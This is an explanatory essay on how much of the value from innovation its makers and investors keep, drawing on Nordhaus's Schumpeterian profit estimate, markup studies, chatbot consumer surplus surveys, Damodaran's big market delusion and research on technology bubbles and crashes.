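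Thakor, Anaya and colleagues (2017), in *Just how good an investment is the biopharmaceutical sector?*, assembled the most complete record, covering 1,066 companies from 1930 to 2015. They found that nearly all biotechnology companies lost money and that the sector's return depended heavily on a few outliers. Thakor explained to the University of Minnesota's Carlson School of Management that the result therefore depended heavily on whether a successful company was classed as biotechnology or as an ordinary drug company. For example, if 99 of 100 equal holdings lose half their value and one rises a hundredfold, the group gains about 50 percent, but if the winner is classed as a drug company, the remaining group has lost 50 percent.

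The investment bank Stifel, which sells biotechnology shares, draws a much more favorable conclusion from the same research. Stifel's *Why Invest in Biotech* (2023) gives average returns from 1980 to 2015 of 14 percent for biotechnology, 13 percent for drug companies and 11 percent for the market. If these are simple averages of yearly returns, they make the most volatile sector look better than it was. A stock that gains 60 percent one year and loses 40 percent the next has an average return of 10 percent, but its owner loses 4 percent over the two years.

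Stifel also reports that the Nasdaq Biotechnology Index rose twentyfold over the thirty years to 2023. The Nasdaq Composite rose almost as much, so investors could have earned a similar return without betting on biotechnology. Stifel estimates that the sector's total value fell 70 percent over the 31 months to November 2023, a loss that would take a 233 percent gain to reverse.

The recovery since then has favored established companies. From the American election in November 2024 to September 11, 2025, the Nasdaq index returned 2.6 percent, while an index of companies still testing their drugs lost 16.5 percent, according to Janus Henderson's *Chart to watch biotech bounces back*. Acker and Lyons (2025) wrote in *Playing the long game in biotech's recovery* in November that the sector was heading for one of its best years since the pandemic, though they manage funds that invest in it and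 so have a reason to be optimistic.

### Trillions from biology

Forecasters have again begun to predict large markets outside medicine. In 2009 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, estimated that biotechnology could contribute up to 2.7 percent of its members' output by 2030, up from less than 1 percent, according to CORDIS's *OECD sets out opportunities and challenges for future bioeconomy*. The McKinsey Global Institute's *The Bio Revolution* (2020) estimated the direct economic impact of about 400 possible uses of biological technologies at $2 trillion to $4 trillion a year between 2030 and 2040. More than half of this would come from outside health care, chiefly from farming, food, consumer products and materials.

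McKinsey's figure includes benefits such as less disease and cheaper production, so much of it would never become company revenue. McKinsey also warned that about 70 percent of the total could depend on whether consumers, society and regulators accept the new products. No one can check the estimate before 2030.

So far, biotechnology has again had more commercial success in medicine than elsewhere. Novo Nordisk uses genetically altered yeast to make part of semaglutide, the diabetes and weight-loss drug sold as Ozempic and Wegovy, which had sales of about $29 billion in 2024. Outside medicine, Amyris, which used engineered yeast to make ingredients for cosmetics and fuels, filed for bankruptcy in 2023. Ginkgo Bioworks, which designs microbes for other companies, went public in 2021 at a valuation of about $15 billion and had lost more than 95 percent of that value by the end of 2024.

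## How much of the value innovators keep

Even successful innovations, such as a drug that passes its trials or a website that attracts customers, create most of their value for people other than their owners. The economist Joseph Schumpeter argued early in the twentieth century that innovators earn extra profit only until imitators catch up. This extra profit, called Schumpeterian profit, is the profit from innovation above the normal return on capital and risk. If a company invests $1 billion in a new process, and investors require 10 percent a year for that kind of risk, only the yearly profit above $100 million is Schumpeterian.

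*Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (Nordhaus 2004) appears to be the first study to estimate this profit for a whole economy. It is the source of the often-quoted figure of "about 2 percent" for the innovators' share.

### How the model works

The model starts with a competitive industry in which price equals cost. An innovation then lowers the cost. In the first year the innovator keeps a fraction *a* of the saving as profit, and buyers get the rest through a lower price. Suppose a machine part costs $10 to make and sells for $10, and a new process cuts the cost to $9. If *a* is 7 percent, the new price is $9.07. The innovator earns 7 cents on each part and the buyer saves 93 cents.

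The innovator's share then shrinks at a yearly rate d, as patents expire, rivals imitate the process and better products arrive. After t years it is a × e^(−dt). If d is 20 percent, the 7 cents falls to 2.6 cents after five years and just under 1 cent after ten, when the buyer saves 99 cents.

An industry earns profit on many past innovations at once. Suppose productivity grows at a steady rate h, so that costs fall by h each year. Costs t years ago were higher than today's by a factor of e^(ht), so that year's innovations saved h × e^(ht) for each dollar of today's cost. Innovators still keep a × e^(−dt) of that saving. Adding up all past years gives the equilibrium margin, which is Schumpeterian profit divided by cost:

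margin = a h ÷ (d − h)

The formula works only if d is larger than h, because otherwise new profits would accumulate faster than old ones decayed. Nordhaus illustrated it with a first-year share of 20 percent, a decay rate of 8 percent and productivity growth of 1.8 percent, which give a margin of 5.8 percent. The American data suggested a margin about a tenth as large.

### The estimate of 2.2 percent

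Nordhaus's data cover American nonfarm business from 1948 to 2001. If innovators kept much of the cost savings from their innovations, the margin, meaning capital owners' income relative to costs, should have risen noticeably whenever productivity grew faster, but it rose only slightly. In one of his eight versions of the estimate, an extra percentage point of productivity growth went with a margin 0.39 percentage points higher.

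Turning that 0.39 into a first-year share, a, requires a decay rate, d. When h is small compared with d, the margin is roughly a h ÷ d, so 0.39 is roughly a ÷ d. Nordhaus could not estimate a and d separately, and a version of the model that follows the margin from year to year gave negative decay rates. He therefore assumed a decay rate of 20 percent, which fits the rate at which owners stop renewing their patents. With that rate, a is about 7.8 percent in this version. Across the eight versions, a ranged from 5.9 to 10.4 percent, and he took 7 percent as his central value.

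Assuming economic growth of 3 percent a year and a discount rate of 10 percent, he concluded that innovators keep 2.2 percent of the present value of all gains from innovation. His other estimates ranged from 1.3 to 3.3 percent.

A simple approximation gives nearly the same answer. Suppose an innovation saves $1 in its first year, and the saving grows with the economy at a rate g forever. At a discount rate of r, the whole saving is worth 1 ÷ (r − g) today, while the innovator's shrinking part is worth a ÷ (r − g + d). Dividing the second by the first gives the capture share, the part of the total value that suppliers keep as profit:

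capture share ≈ a (r − g) ÷ (r − g + d) = 0.07 × 0.07 ÷ 0.27 ≈ 1.8%

Nordhaus doesn't give the formula behind his 2.2 percent, but the approximation matches it if *a* is 8.3 percent, the average of his eight versions. Without decay, innovators would keep 7 percent forever, so imitation and obsolescence reduce what they keep by about three-quarters.

By these estimates, Schumpeterian profit came to about half a percent of business output and 3.8 percent of corporate profits. It added only 0.19 percentage points a year to the return on capital.

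The 2.2 percent is a share of the present value of everyone's gains, not of one year's revenue, so multiplying a TAM by it would not give a valid profit forecast.

### The alchemist fallacy

Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, a revised version of the study, blamed the 1990s bubble in technology shares on the alchemist fallacy, the mistake of valuing a newly abundant good at the price it had when it was scarce. The alchemists were partly right about the science. Harford (2015), in *It’s tough turning ideas into gold*, recalls that researchers made a few atoms of gold from bismuth in 1980, at a cost of one quadrillion dollars an ounce. But even with a cheap method, the alchemists' economics would have failed, because the price of gold would have fallen as it became abundant.

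Suppose an alchemist learns to make gold for $100 an ounce while it sells for $2,000 and people buy 100 million ounces a year. He expects to earn $1,900 on each ounce, or $190 billion a year. Once others learn the method, competition pushes the price toward $100 and his profit toward zero. Buyers then save at least the $190 billion a year he expected to earn. Valuing a machine's work at the wages of the people it replaces risks the same mistake, because competition can push the price of that work below those wages.

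To test whether innovation could explain the boom in share prices, Nordhaus treated computers, software and communications as 5 percent of a $10 trillion economy, or $500 billion. He supposed that productivity in these industries began to grow by 15 percent a year, which would save $75 billion in the first year. If the companies captured most of the savings and kept them for a long time, their shares should have gained about $5.8 trillion, which is close to what they did gain from 1995 to 2000. He calculated that the gain should have been only $410 billion if the companies captured 7 percent.

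The study gives two inconsistent figures for the share of value that companies capture in its high-capture case: 90 percent in the text and 50 percent in a footnote listing the assumptions. *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a summary from the study's publisher, NBER, also gives 90 percent. If the gain in value is proportional to the share captured, 7 percent capture would justify about $450 billion starting from the 90 percent case and about $810 billion starting from the 50 percent case. (The published $410 billion is almost exactly 7 percent of $5.8 trillion, as it would be if the high-capture case assumed 100 percent capture.) Even $810 billion would leave 86 percent of the rise unexplained.

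Faster economic growth wouldn't add much to share values on these estimates either. If productivity growth across the economy rose permanently from 1 to 2 percent a year, the present value of Schumpeterian profits would increase from 4.8 to 10.8 percent of one year's corporate output.

Nordhaus expected technology companies to keep even less than the average company, because new rivals could enter easily and information is expensive to produce but cheap to copy. In his example, competing with the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* had once meant hiring a large staff of scholars and editors, but by 2004 Microsoft was giving some readers its Encarta encyclopedia free online. Microsoft closed Encarta in 2009, after Wikipedia had taken most of its readers.

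### Normal returns and the decay rate

Investors receive more than the 2.2 percent, because they also earn a normal return on the money they put in. An economist writing for Econlib (2004) found the low figure unsurprising because corporate profits were only 10 or 15 percent of GDP, and much of that was the return on ordinary buildings and equipment. The economist couldn't follow how Nordhaus reached 2.2 percent, though, and doubted anyone should "carve that figure in stone."

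The normal return on research is probably several times larger than the Schumpeterian profit. Jones and Summers (2020), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, estimate what a dollar of research and development (R&D) is worth to society by dividing the present value of the growth it produces by its cost:

benefit per dollar = (growth rate ÷ discount rate) ÷ (R&D ÷ GDP)

With growth of 1.8 percent a year, R&D at 2.7 percent of GDP and a discount rate of 5 percent, each dollar of R&D produces about $13 of benefits. A company whose research earns only a normal return gets back $1 of that in present value, or about 7.5 percent. Adding the 2.2 percent brings investors' total share to about 10 percent. This total is rough, partly because the two studies use different discount rates. Jones and Summers also first assume that R&D produces all growth. When they allow for slow adoption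 and for the investment in equipment that new ideas require, the benefit per dollar falls, which would make the investors' share larger.

A company that earns only a normal return is worth what it has invested. Someone who pays $5 billion for a company that has invested $1 billion is therefore counting on Schumpeterian profits with a present value of $4 billion.

The assumed decay rate has only a modest effect on the study's result. Published estimates of the rate range from 10 to 25 percent a year, and Nordhaus tried rates from 10 to 40 percent. The table shows how the capture share, calculated with the approximation, changes with the decay rate in the version described above.

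| Assumed decay rate | First-year share | Schumpeterian profit as share of output | Capture share (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.9% | 0.60% | 1.6% |
| 20% | 7.8% | 0.55% | 2.0% |
| 30% | 11.7% | 0.54% | 2.2% |
| 40% | 15.7% | 0.53% | 2.3% |

The data determine only the ratio of the first-year share (a) to the decay rate (d), so a faster decay requires a larger first-year share, and their effects on the capture share nearly cancel. In one of the other versions, the capture share varies more, from 0.7 to 2.1 percent by the same approximation.

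Business cycles could also distort the estimate, because productivity and profits both rise in good years for reasons unrelated to innovation. That would make innovators' share look too large in yearly data. But when Nordhaus used ten-year averages, which smooth out most of the cycle, he got larger first-year shares of 9 to 10 percent.

### One average for very different innovations

The 2.2 percent covers every source of productivity growth, including better weather forecasts, which nobody owns, and ideas that American companies copied from abroad. If products that someone could protect produced a fifth of the gains and earned all the Schumpeterian profit, their owners would have kept 11 percent of the value those products created.

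The share of value that innovators keep can vary widely in medicine. *COVID-19 Biopharmaceutical Innovation and Industry Appropriation* (Philipson, Fendrick and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier estimates for other drugs and vaccines and adds new ones for COVID-19.

| Product | Share of value kept by its makers |
|---|---|
| COVID-19 vaccines | at most 0.2–2.6% |
| COVID-19 treatments | at most 0.5–4.6% |
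| Childhood vaccines in the US | 1.8% |
| HPV vaccines, 2006–2014 | about 10% |
| HIV drugs | 5% in one study, 44% in another |
| Statins (cholesterol drugs), 1987–2008 | 24% |
| Trastuzumab (breast cancer drug) | 24–71% |

The COVID-19 shares are upper limits because Philipson and colleagues used companies' revenue instead of their profit. They compared that revenue with the value of the deaths and lost output that the products might have prevented, counting each life at $11.4 million. For vaccines, their estimates of total value range from $2.3 trillion to $12.5 trillion, depending on what they assumed would have happened without vaccines. Regeneron, which sold one of the treatments, partly funded the work, and drug companies benefit from evidence that they keep little of the value they create.

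The two HIV studies cover different years and count value differently. The one that found 44 percent included value lost because high prices kept some patients from buying the drugs. This lost value was 41 percent of the total, and patients got 16 percent.

All of these products succeeded, so their shares leave out the money that companies lost on failures. Still, a strong patent can evidently raise an innovator's share to at least ten times the economy's average while it lasts. Another study in the review found that producers kept 20 to 43 percent of the value under patent and 1 percent afterward. In medicine, then, the innovator's share can drop suddenly when a patent ends instead of shrinking smoothly as in Nordhaus's model.

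### Markups and the largest technology companies

Nordhaus's data end in 2001, before Google went public or Facebook existed. If companies have since become better at keeping the gains from innovation, their markups should have risen. A markup is the price of a product divided by its marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit.

In *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (2020), Jan De Loecker and colleagues estimated that the average American markup rose from 21 percent above marginal cost in 1980 to 61 percent in 2016. In a 2026 comment of the same name, Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu found that the study's computer code had left out 27 percent of the available observations, which the study did not disclose. When they restored these observations and excluded finance and insurance, the average markup rose only from just below 30 percent in the mid-1980s to about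 35 percent in 2016.

Financial companies distort the average markup because the data usually include the interest they receive in sales but exclude the interest they pay from costs. On this basis, the estimated markup of the mortgage company Fannie Mae rose from 267 percent in 2011 to 2,130 percent in 2016.

The original authors replied that the new result came from unusual drug companies, but Benkard and colleagues got much the same result after removing the whole drug industry. De Loecker and Eeckhout still conclude in *The Macroeconomics of Market Power* that markups and profit rates have risen since 1980. Fernald, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) review the methods in *Micro and Macro Perspectives on Production-Based Markups* and consider the question far from settled.

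Both sides agree that sales have shifted toward companies with high markups. In the corrected data, markups within the average company fell, while the highest markups in the economy rose. This would fit an economy in which a few innovators keep much more than before and most companies keep no more, but a high markup doesn't prove high profit. Fernald and colleagues give the relationship as

profit share of revenue = 1 − (average cost ÷ marginal cost) ÷ markup

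Suppose a software company's marginal cost is $10 per customer and it charges $30, a markup of 3. If the cost of writing the software raises the average cost to $27 per customer, the company's profit is $3 per customer, or 10 percent of revenue. If the average cost is $30, the company makes no profit, even though its markup is still 3.

The profits of the largest technology companies are more direct evidence. Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together earned about $400 billion in 2024. If Schumpeterian profit were still half a percent of American business output, it would have been about $110 billion that year for all companies combined. If half of the five companies' profit came from abroad, and they needed $50 billion of the rest to give investors a normal return, the remaining $150 billion would still exceed that $110 billion.

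These deductions are guesses, and some of the profit may come from a lack of competition rather than recent innovation. Still, the comparison suggests that 2.2 percent is too low for a company that comes to dominate its market, and that the average may have risen since 2001.

### Free digital goods

Large profits can still be a small part of the value that users receive, especially if the product is free. In *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being* (2019), Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up online services. The median answer for search engines was about $17,500 a year. Google's American revenue in 2017, mostly from advertisers, was roughly $210 per adult, or about 1 percent of that amount. The survey answers probably overstate what search companies could have charged, because people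 can name a sum far larger than they could ever pay.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, used the same approach for chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. They offered each person one randomly chosen amount between $1 and $500 to go without all such tools for a month. From the share who refused each amount, they estimated an average value of $98 a month in July 2025 and $124.50 in March 2026. Across all adult users in the United States, this amounts to a yearly consumer surplus of $116 billion at the first date and $172 billion at the second.

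The revenue figure is $14.2 billion, the research firm Gartner's July 2025 forecast of worldwide consumer spending for that year. Set against $172 billion in American benefits, revenue would be 14.2 ÷ (14.2 + 172), or about 8 percent of the combined value, and profit would be smaller still. This calculation overstates the companies' share by comparing worldwide revenue with American benefits, but understates it by leaving out what businesses pay, although nearly half of the people surveyed used the tools for work.

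Users also vary widely around the average. Half of them would have given up chatbots for about $11 a month in March 2026, while 12 percent refused even $500. A company that charges everyone the same price can't collect most of the value from the users who value its product most without losing the rest. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in how much users of different chatbots valued access. If users see the products as close substitutes, competition will hold prices down however much people value having a chatbot.

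Collis estimated that consumers received about 93 percent of the benefits in 2024, leaving about 7 percent as revenue. Nguyen's update in *What is generative AI worth?* puts consumer surplus at $183 billion in July 2026. The value per user had fallen slightly since March, so the increase in surplus came from new users.

### Newer estimates

Nobody seems to have repeated Nordhaus's calculation for the whole economy with data from after 2001. The closest recent work, *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2018), compares what an extra dollar of R&D earns for the company that spends it with what it earns for society. It covers 1,985 American companies with patents, with data up to 2015. It uses patents to measure how closely companies' technologies overlapped, and sales in each industry to measure how directly they competed. A company's market value rose with research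 by companies with similar technology and fell with research by its competitors.

One study estimated that research spending returned 57.7 percent to society and 13.6 percent to the company, so the company received about a quarter of the total. Earlier work with the same method put the company's share at more than a third. These shares are much larger than the 2.2 percent estimate partly because they include the normal return on research spending. They also cover only companies with patents, which are better able than most to protect their ideas.

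Okumura (2026), in *Allocative Efficiency and the Returns to Innovation*, argues that the usual method overstates the innovator's share of the return to society because it counts the full price of sales taken from rivals as the innovator's gain. A company that has already chosen its most profitable output gains almost nothing from one more sale, because it has to cut its price to make that sale and so earns less on all its others. Using the same estimates of how knowledge spreads between companies, society's return is 2.62 times the company's by the usual method, a company share of 38 percent, and 6.24 times by Okumura's, a share of 16 percent.

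## What investors pay and why share prices rise and fall

A company that keeps an unusually large part of the value it creates can still be a poor investment if its shares cost too much. Shares in new technologies have often risen steeply and then collapsed. Some economists think investors paid too much because they were overconfident, while others think the prices were reasonable given what anyone knew at the time.

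### The big market delusion

*The Big Market Delusion* (Cornell and Damodaran, 2020) attributes the pattern to overconfidence. Founders are unusually sure of their products, and venture capitalists of their ability to pick winners. In *Big Markets, Over Confidence and the Macro Delusion!*, Damodaran (2015) imagines seven entrepreneurs who see the same large market at about the same time. Each has a plan that makes sense by itself, and each finds funding. Even if the market grows as fast as they all expect, they can't all win it.

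Investors rarely notice the problem, because they tend to price young companies on their users or revenue and don't work out what market share would justify the price. The high prices also attract more entrants, which lowers everyone's growth and margins. Damodaran expects the overpricing to be worst in markets that are very large, where nobody yet knows how to make money, or where one company could take most of the sales.

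Suppose five companies are competing for a market that will have sales of $100 billion in ten years, and investors price each of them as if it will win 40 percent of those sales. Sales of $40 billion at a 20 percent margin give a profit of $8 billion, and at 15 times profit the company would then be worth $120 billion. Discounted at 12 percent a year, that future value is worth about $39 billion today, or about $193 billion for all five companies.

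Together, these prices require $200 billion of sales, twice the size of the market. If the five companies split the actual $100 billion, they will be worth $300 billion in ten years, and their investors as a group will earn 4.5 percent a year instead of 12. If competition also halves the margin, the group will lose 22 percent of its money. One of the five may still win 40 percent of the market and give its shareholders the return they hoped for.

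Investors need not expect each company to win exactly 40 percent of the market. They would pay about the same for a 40 percent chance of winning all of it, and five such chances add up to an impossible 200 percent. But if sales turn out to be $200 billion, all five prices are right. Showing that a group of companies is overpriced therefore requires a good estimate of the market's size.

### Online advertising and cannabis

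In August 2015 Damodaran examined whether investors were overvaluing online advertising companies. He used each listed company's market value to calculate its breakeven revenue, the revenue it would need in 2025 for investors to earn their required return. Investors valued Facebook's business at $246 billion at the time. If they required a 9 percent return and Facebook's operating margin stayed at 32 percent, its revenue would have to grow from $14.6 billion to $129 billion, or about 24 percent a year.

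The combined breakeven revenue from online advertising for all the companies on Damodaran's list was $523 billion. Advertisers worldwide spent $545 billion in 2014, including $138 billion online. Under assumptions he considered optimistic, with half of all advertising moving online, the online market would reach $466 billion in 2025. He concluded that the companies were collectively overpriced, especially since his list left out private companies such as Snapchat.

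Google and Facebook's parent, Meta, alone took in about $490 billion from advertising in 2025. Meta's total revenue was about $201 billion, more than one and a half times what its 2015 share price required. Damodaran's arithmetic was sound, but he had underestimated the market, as he had with Uber. In an earlier version of the test, Damodaran (2013) used $303 billion as the optimistic figure for the market in 2023, when the two companies took in about $370 billion.

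Damodaran could have seen the error fairly early. By his own later figures, online advertising grew from 25 percent of all advertising in 2014 to 39 percent in 2017, so it was quickly approaching the 50 percent he had allowed for 2025. But *The Market is Huge! Revisiting the Big Market Delusion* (Damodaran, 2019) still treated online advertising as a slowly correcting case of the delusion. It put the breakeven revenue for 2029 at $573 billion. At their present growth rates, Google and Meta alone will pass that figure well before 2029.

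The gains went to very few companies. In 2017 Google had 42 percent of the online market and Facebook had 21 percent. By 2019 shares of Snap and Twitter had done poorly because investors doubted that either company would make much money. In his 2015 slides, *The Macro Delusion*, Damodaran had allowed that up to three of the companies might be underpriced because they would turn out to be the winners. Google and Facebook alone evidently brought in nearly all the revenue that investors had expected from the whole group.

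Online retail in 1999 and cannabis in 2018 fit the theory better. More than two-thirds of the online retailers listed in March 2000 failed. In October 2018, as Canada legalized recreational cannabis, the ten largest cannabis companies had a combined market value of more than $48 billion. None had revenue above $68 million, so investors were paying more than 70 times their combined sales. Forecasts of world cannabis sales in 2024 ranged from $70 billion to nearly $150 billion, but investors gave little thought to new entrants or illegal dealers, who could undercut the legal price.

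Within about a year, cannabis shares lost more than half their value, although little had changed in the business. Tilray, the most valuable of the ten, fell by 81 percent and Canopy Growth by 39 percent. By the end of 2024, both were more than 95 percent below their October 2018 prices.

### A rational explanation

*Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) argues that prices can also rise and fall without anyone being overconfident, because the kind of risk a new technology carries changes as widespread use becomes more likely. While only a few small companies use the technology, its failure would hurt only those companies, and an investor who owns many different shares would barely notice. Investors therefore accept a fairly low return on these shares, which means they pay a high price. Once the whole economy is likely to depend on the technology, a disappointment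 would hurt everything the investor owns at once. Investors then demand a higher return, so the price falls.

For example, a company that is expected to earn $10 a share every year is worth $200 a share at a discount rate of 5 percent. If the success of its technology raises the expected profit to $12 but the discount rate rises to 8 percent, the share is worth only $150, and shareholders have lost a quarter of their money despite the good news.

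In the model, investors start with no idea whether the technology will help or harm. Their estimate of its effect on the yearly return on capital is zero, give or take 4 percentage points. They learn from small-scale use for eight years and then decide whether the whole economy should switch. They switch only if their estimate of the gain has risen above

threshold = −ln(1 − c) ÷ A + ½ (k − 1) A s²

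Here c is the cost of switching as a share of capital, k measures how much people dislike risk, and s is the remaining uncertainty about the gain. A is somewhat less than the number of years left to enjoy the gain, because productivity takes time to adjust. The baseline values are c = 0.1, k = 4, s = 3.5 percentage points and A = 19.2. With these values, the cost of switching accounts for 0.5 percentage points of the threshold and risk for 3.5, so people adopt the technology only if they expect it to add at least 4 percentage points a year.

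On these numbers, a new technology starts with only about a 2 percent chance of adoption, so its risk stays confined to a few companies at first. The low chance also means the historical record can mislead, because the technologies that become famous are the ones the economy adopted. Pástor and Veronesi simulated 50,000 cases, and across all of them investors earned on average exactly the return they expected. Share prices rose and fell in a bubble pattern only in the cases where the technology was adopted. On this account, nobody could have predicted the bubbles that are visible in hindsight.

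Pástor and Veronesi tested the model on American share prices from 1992 to 2005, using the Nasdaq index for the new technology and shares on the older exchanges for the rest of the economy. The main evidence is beta, which measures how strongly a share moves with the rest of the market. A share with a beta of 2 tends to move by 2 percent when other shares move by 1 percent. The Nasdaq's beta doubled from 1.0 in 1997 to 2.0 in mid-2002, as the model predicts if the internet's risk was spreading to the whole economy. The volatility of Nasdaq shares rose from 11 percent a year in 1995 to 47 percent in early 2002, and that of other shares rose from 8 to 21 percent. Productivity growth then rose from about 1 percent a year to 2.5 percent by 2004.

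They found a similar pattern in American railroads from 1830 to 1861. In the 1830s and 1840s it was far from clear that railroads would replace canals, which were cheaper for freight. The network grew from about 9,000 miles in 1850 to more than 30,000 in 1860, and in 1856 the first railroad bridge crossed the Mississippi. The beta of railroad shares rose from about 0.2 in 1850 to 1.8 in 1856. From June 1853 to October 1857, railroad shares fell by 58 percent and other shares by 34 percent, just as railroads were becoming the country's main form of transport. Investors paid 25 times yearly dividends for railroad shares in 1846 but only 6.5 times in 1857.

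The railroad data are limited, because no month before 1848 has usable returns for more than five railroad companies and each estimate of beta uses 36 monthly observations. A banking panic also struck in the autumn of 1857, although share prices had begun to fall well before it. Pástor and Veronesi acknowledge that irrational investors may have contributed to such episodes and that their model can't explain why companies built far more fiber-optic cable in the 1990s than anyone needed.

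### The 2026 critique

Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, argue that Pástor and Veronesi's model doesn't normally produce a bubble. Pástor and Veronesi had solved a simpler version, in which the economy can adopt the technology only on one preset date, and a more realistic version, in which it can adopt whenever that seems best. They wrote that the two gave very similar results. Gutierrez and Ready reran the original code and found that, with the baseline numbers, share prices rise and fall only if the date is preset. If people can choose the date, prices rise steadily until adoption.

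The difference had been easy to miss because, for the realistic version, Pástor and Veronesi reported the ratio of share prices to book value (roughly, the capital that companies have invested), not the prices themselves. The ratio rises and then falls, but late in the process book value grows faster than the ratio falls, so prices keep rising.

Gutierrez and Ready explain the result with an approximation:

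log price ≈ w × log(price if never adopted) + (1 − w) × log(price if adopted now)

where w is the expected wait for adoption as a fraction of the time remaining. On the baseline numbers, after eight years the "never" price is nearly six times the "now" price for the same expected profits, because adoption makes the shares so much riskier. Just before a preset date, a little good news can therefore do great damage. If it raises the chance of adoption from 50 to 60 percent, the extra risk alone takes about 16 percent off the price. When people can choose the date, the same news only brings adoption somewhat closer. If it shortens the expected wait by six months out of 22 years, the extra risk takes off about 4 percent, and higher expected profits more than make up for it.

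They tried 16 other combinations of the main assumptions and found no bubble in any of them around the typical adoption date. They could produce a bubble only by assuming that profits return to normal implausibly fast after good or bad news.

Gutierrez and Ready also looked for signs of the mechanism in the dot-com crash. If Pástor and Veronesi are right, prices should have fallen while profits were still improving. Gutierrez and Ready took the fifth of Nasdaq companies with the highest prices relative to sales at the end of 1996 and compared their share prices with analysts' profit forecasts and actual profits. Profits fell steeply along with prices. A collapse in profits explains the crash more simply than a change in the type of risk, though it doesn't explain why the Nasdaq's beta doubled.

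Gutierrez and Ready make the same comparison for companies held by five funds that specialize in AI. From October 2022 to December 2025, these companies' prices and profits rose together. They argue that the original mechanism should by now be pushing prices down, because many businesses already use AI. This evidence is weaker because, as they concede, nobody can measure how likely investors think the whole economy is to adopt AI.

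The critique doesn't affect an older, simpler argument by Pástor and Veronesi that uncertainty about growth raises a share's value. Suppose a company will earn $1 a share next year and the discount rate is 10 percent. If profit is sure to grow by 4 percent a year forever, the share is worth 1 ÷ (0.10 − 0.04), or about $17. If the permanent growth rate is equally likely to be 0 or 8 percent, the share is worth either $10 or $50, which averages $30. Expected growth is 4 percent in both cases, but the share is worth nearly twice as much when growth is uncertain. If growth then turns out to be zero, the price falls from $30 to $10, even though $30 was a reasonable price given what investors knew.

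### What happens after a sharp rise

If investors systematically overpay for fashionable industries, a sharp rise in prices should be followed by poor returns. The economist Eugene Fama has long denied that anyone can identify bubbles in advance. Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018), in *Bubbles for Fama*, tested this on every American industry since 1928 whose shares had more than doubled in two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. They found 40 such episodes and defined a crash as a fall of 40 percent or more at some point within the next two years. They repeated the test on 107 episodes in 31 countries, using data from the 1980s onward.

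| Episodes | Number | Average return over the next two years | Compared with the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, crashed | 21 | −42% | −29 points |
| US, did not crash | 19 | +46% | +31 points |
| Other countries, crashed | 53 | −38% | −13 points |
| Other countries, did not crash | 54 | +51% | +13 points |

Fama was right about average returns. Over two years, the 40 American industries together earned the same as the market. Both returned about zero, 10 percentage points less than Treasury bills.

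But the risk of a crash was predictable. An industry that had beaten the market by 50 percentage points over two years had a 20 percent chance of crashing. At 100 points the chance was 53 percent, and at 150 points it was 80 percent. Average returns stayed ordinary because many of the industries that didn't crash kept rising. Health care shares, for example, more than doubled in the two years to April 1978 and then gained another 70 percent over the next two years.

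Even a correct prediction of a crash was hard to profit from. In the American cases that ended in a crash, prices rose another 30 percent on average before they peaked. Software shares met the test in March 1999 and gained 59 percent more over the next 11 months. Someone who bet against them in March could have run out of money before the crash.

Greenwood and colleagues also found warning signs of crashes and low later returns. Prices were more likely to crash if they had become more volatile, if their rise had sped up, if companies were issuing many new shares, or if the shares of newer companies had risen more than those of older ones. Sales growth did not distinguish the American industries that crashed from the rest. These results favor overpricing over a purely rational account, in which nobody could have foreseen the low returns. But the sample is small, and many of the episodes overlap.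 Four of the 21 American crashes came from the boom of the late 1920s, and another four from the technology boom of the late 1990s.

### Long-run returns to new industries

Over many decades, an industry's growth is a poor guide to its shareholders' returns. Railroads made up 63 percent of the value of the American stock market in 1900 and make up less than 1 percent today. Yet Dimson, Marsh and Staunton (2026) found in *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026* that railroad shares have beaten both the American market and their newer competitors since 1900.

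A shrinking industry can return more to shareholders than a growing one if its shares are cheap enough. Suppose a railroad's profits fall by 2 percent a year, it pays them all out as dividends, and its shares stay at 8 times profit. Shareholders receive 12.5 percent a year in dividends and lose 2 percent on the share price, for a return of about 10.5 percent. If an airline's profits grow by 6 percent a year, it pays out half of them, and its shares stay at 50 times profit, shareholders earn only about 7 percent, with 1 percent from dividends and 6 percent from the rising share price.

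The railroad record is weak evidence about investing in a new technology, though, because American railroads were already about 70 years old in 1900. Many had also gone bankrupt in the 1890s, so earlier investors had already taken those losses by the time the buyers of 1900 invested. The buyers of 1853 are a closer comparison, and they lost more than half their money in four years.

Technology shares returned 14.1 percent a year over the 29 years covered by the yearbook, compared with 10.0 percent for the American market, according to Cambridge Judge Business School. At those rates, $1 would have grown to about $46 in technology shares and $16 in the market. Even investors who bought technology shares in March 2000, at the top of the boom, were ahead of the market by the end of the period.

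The internet stocks of 1999 probably did not match the market, but that is compatible with this result. The technology sector includes established companies such as Microsoft, and it adds new winners as they list their shares, such as Google and Meta, which an investor who bought a fixed list of internet companies in 1999 would have missed. The comparison ends after several years of large gains in AI-related shares, so a crash now would make the technology record look worse.

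### The case for bubbles

Cornell and Damodaran argue that governments should not prevent bubbles, because the innovation bubbles pay for is worth more than the volatility they cause. "Every bubble leaves residue," Damodaran told CNBC in 2024, as Daniel reports in *NYU Stern’s ‘Dean of Valuation’ doesn’t see ‘what’s so bad about bubbles’* (2024). The dot-com bubble left Amazon, and the British railway mania of the 1840s left a national rail network. The historian Edward Chancellor adds that the railway mania moved money from middle-class speculators to poor laborers.

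The economic argument for this view is that innovators keep only part of the value they create, so investors who judge their chances correctly will turn down projects that would benefit society. For example, an experiment might cost $100 million and have a 10 percent chance of producing something worth $700 million to investors and $5 billion to society as a whole. Investors can expect only $70 million, so they should refuse, although society can expect $500 million. If they wrongly believe the chance is 20 percent, they expect $140 million and pay for the experiment, in effect subsidizing research at their own expense.

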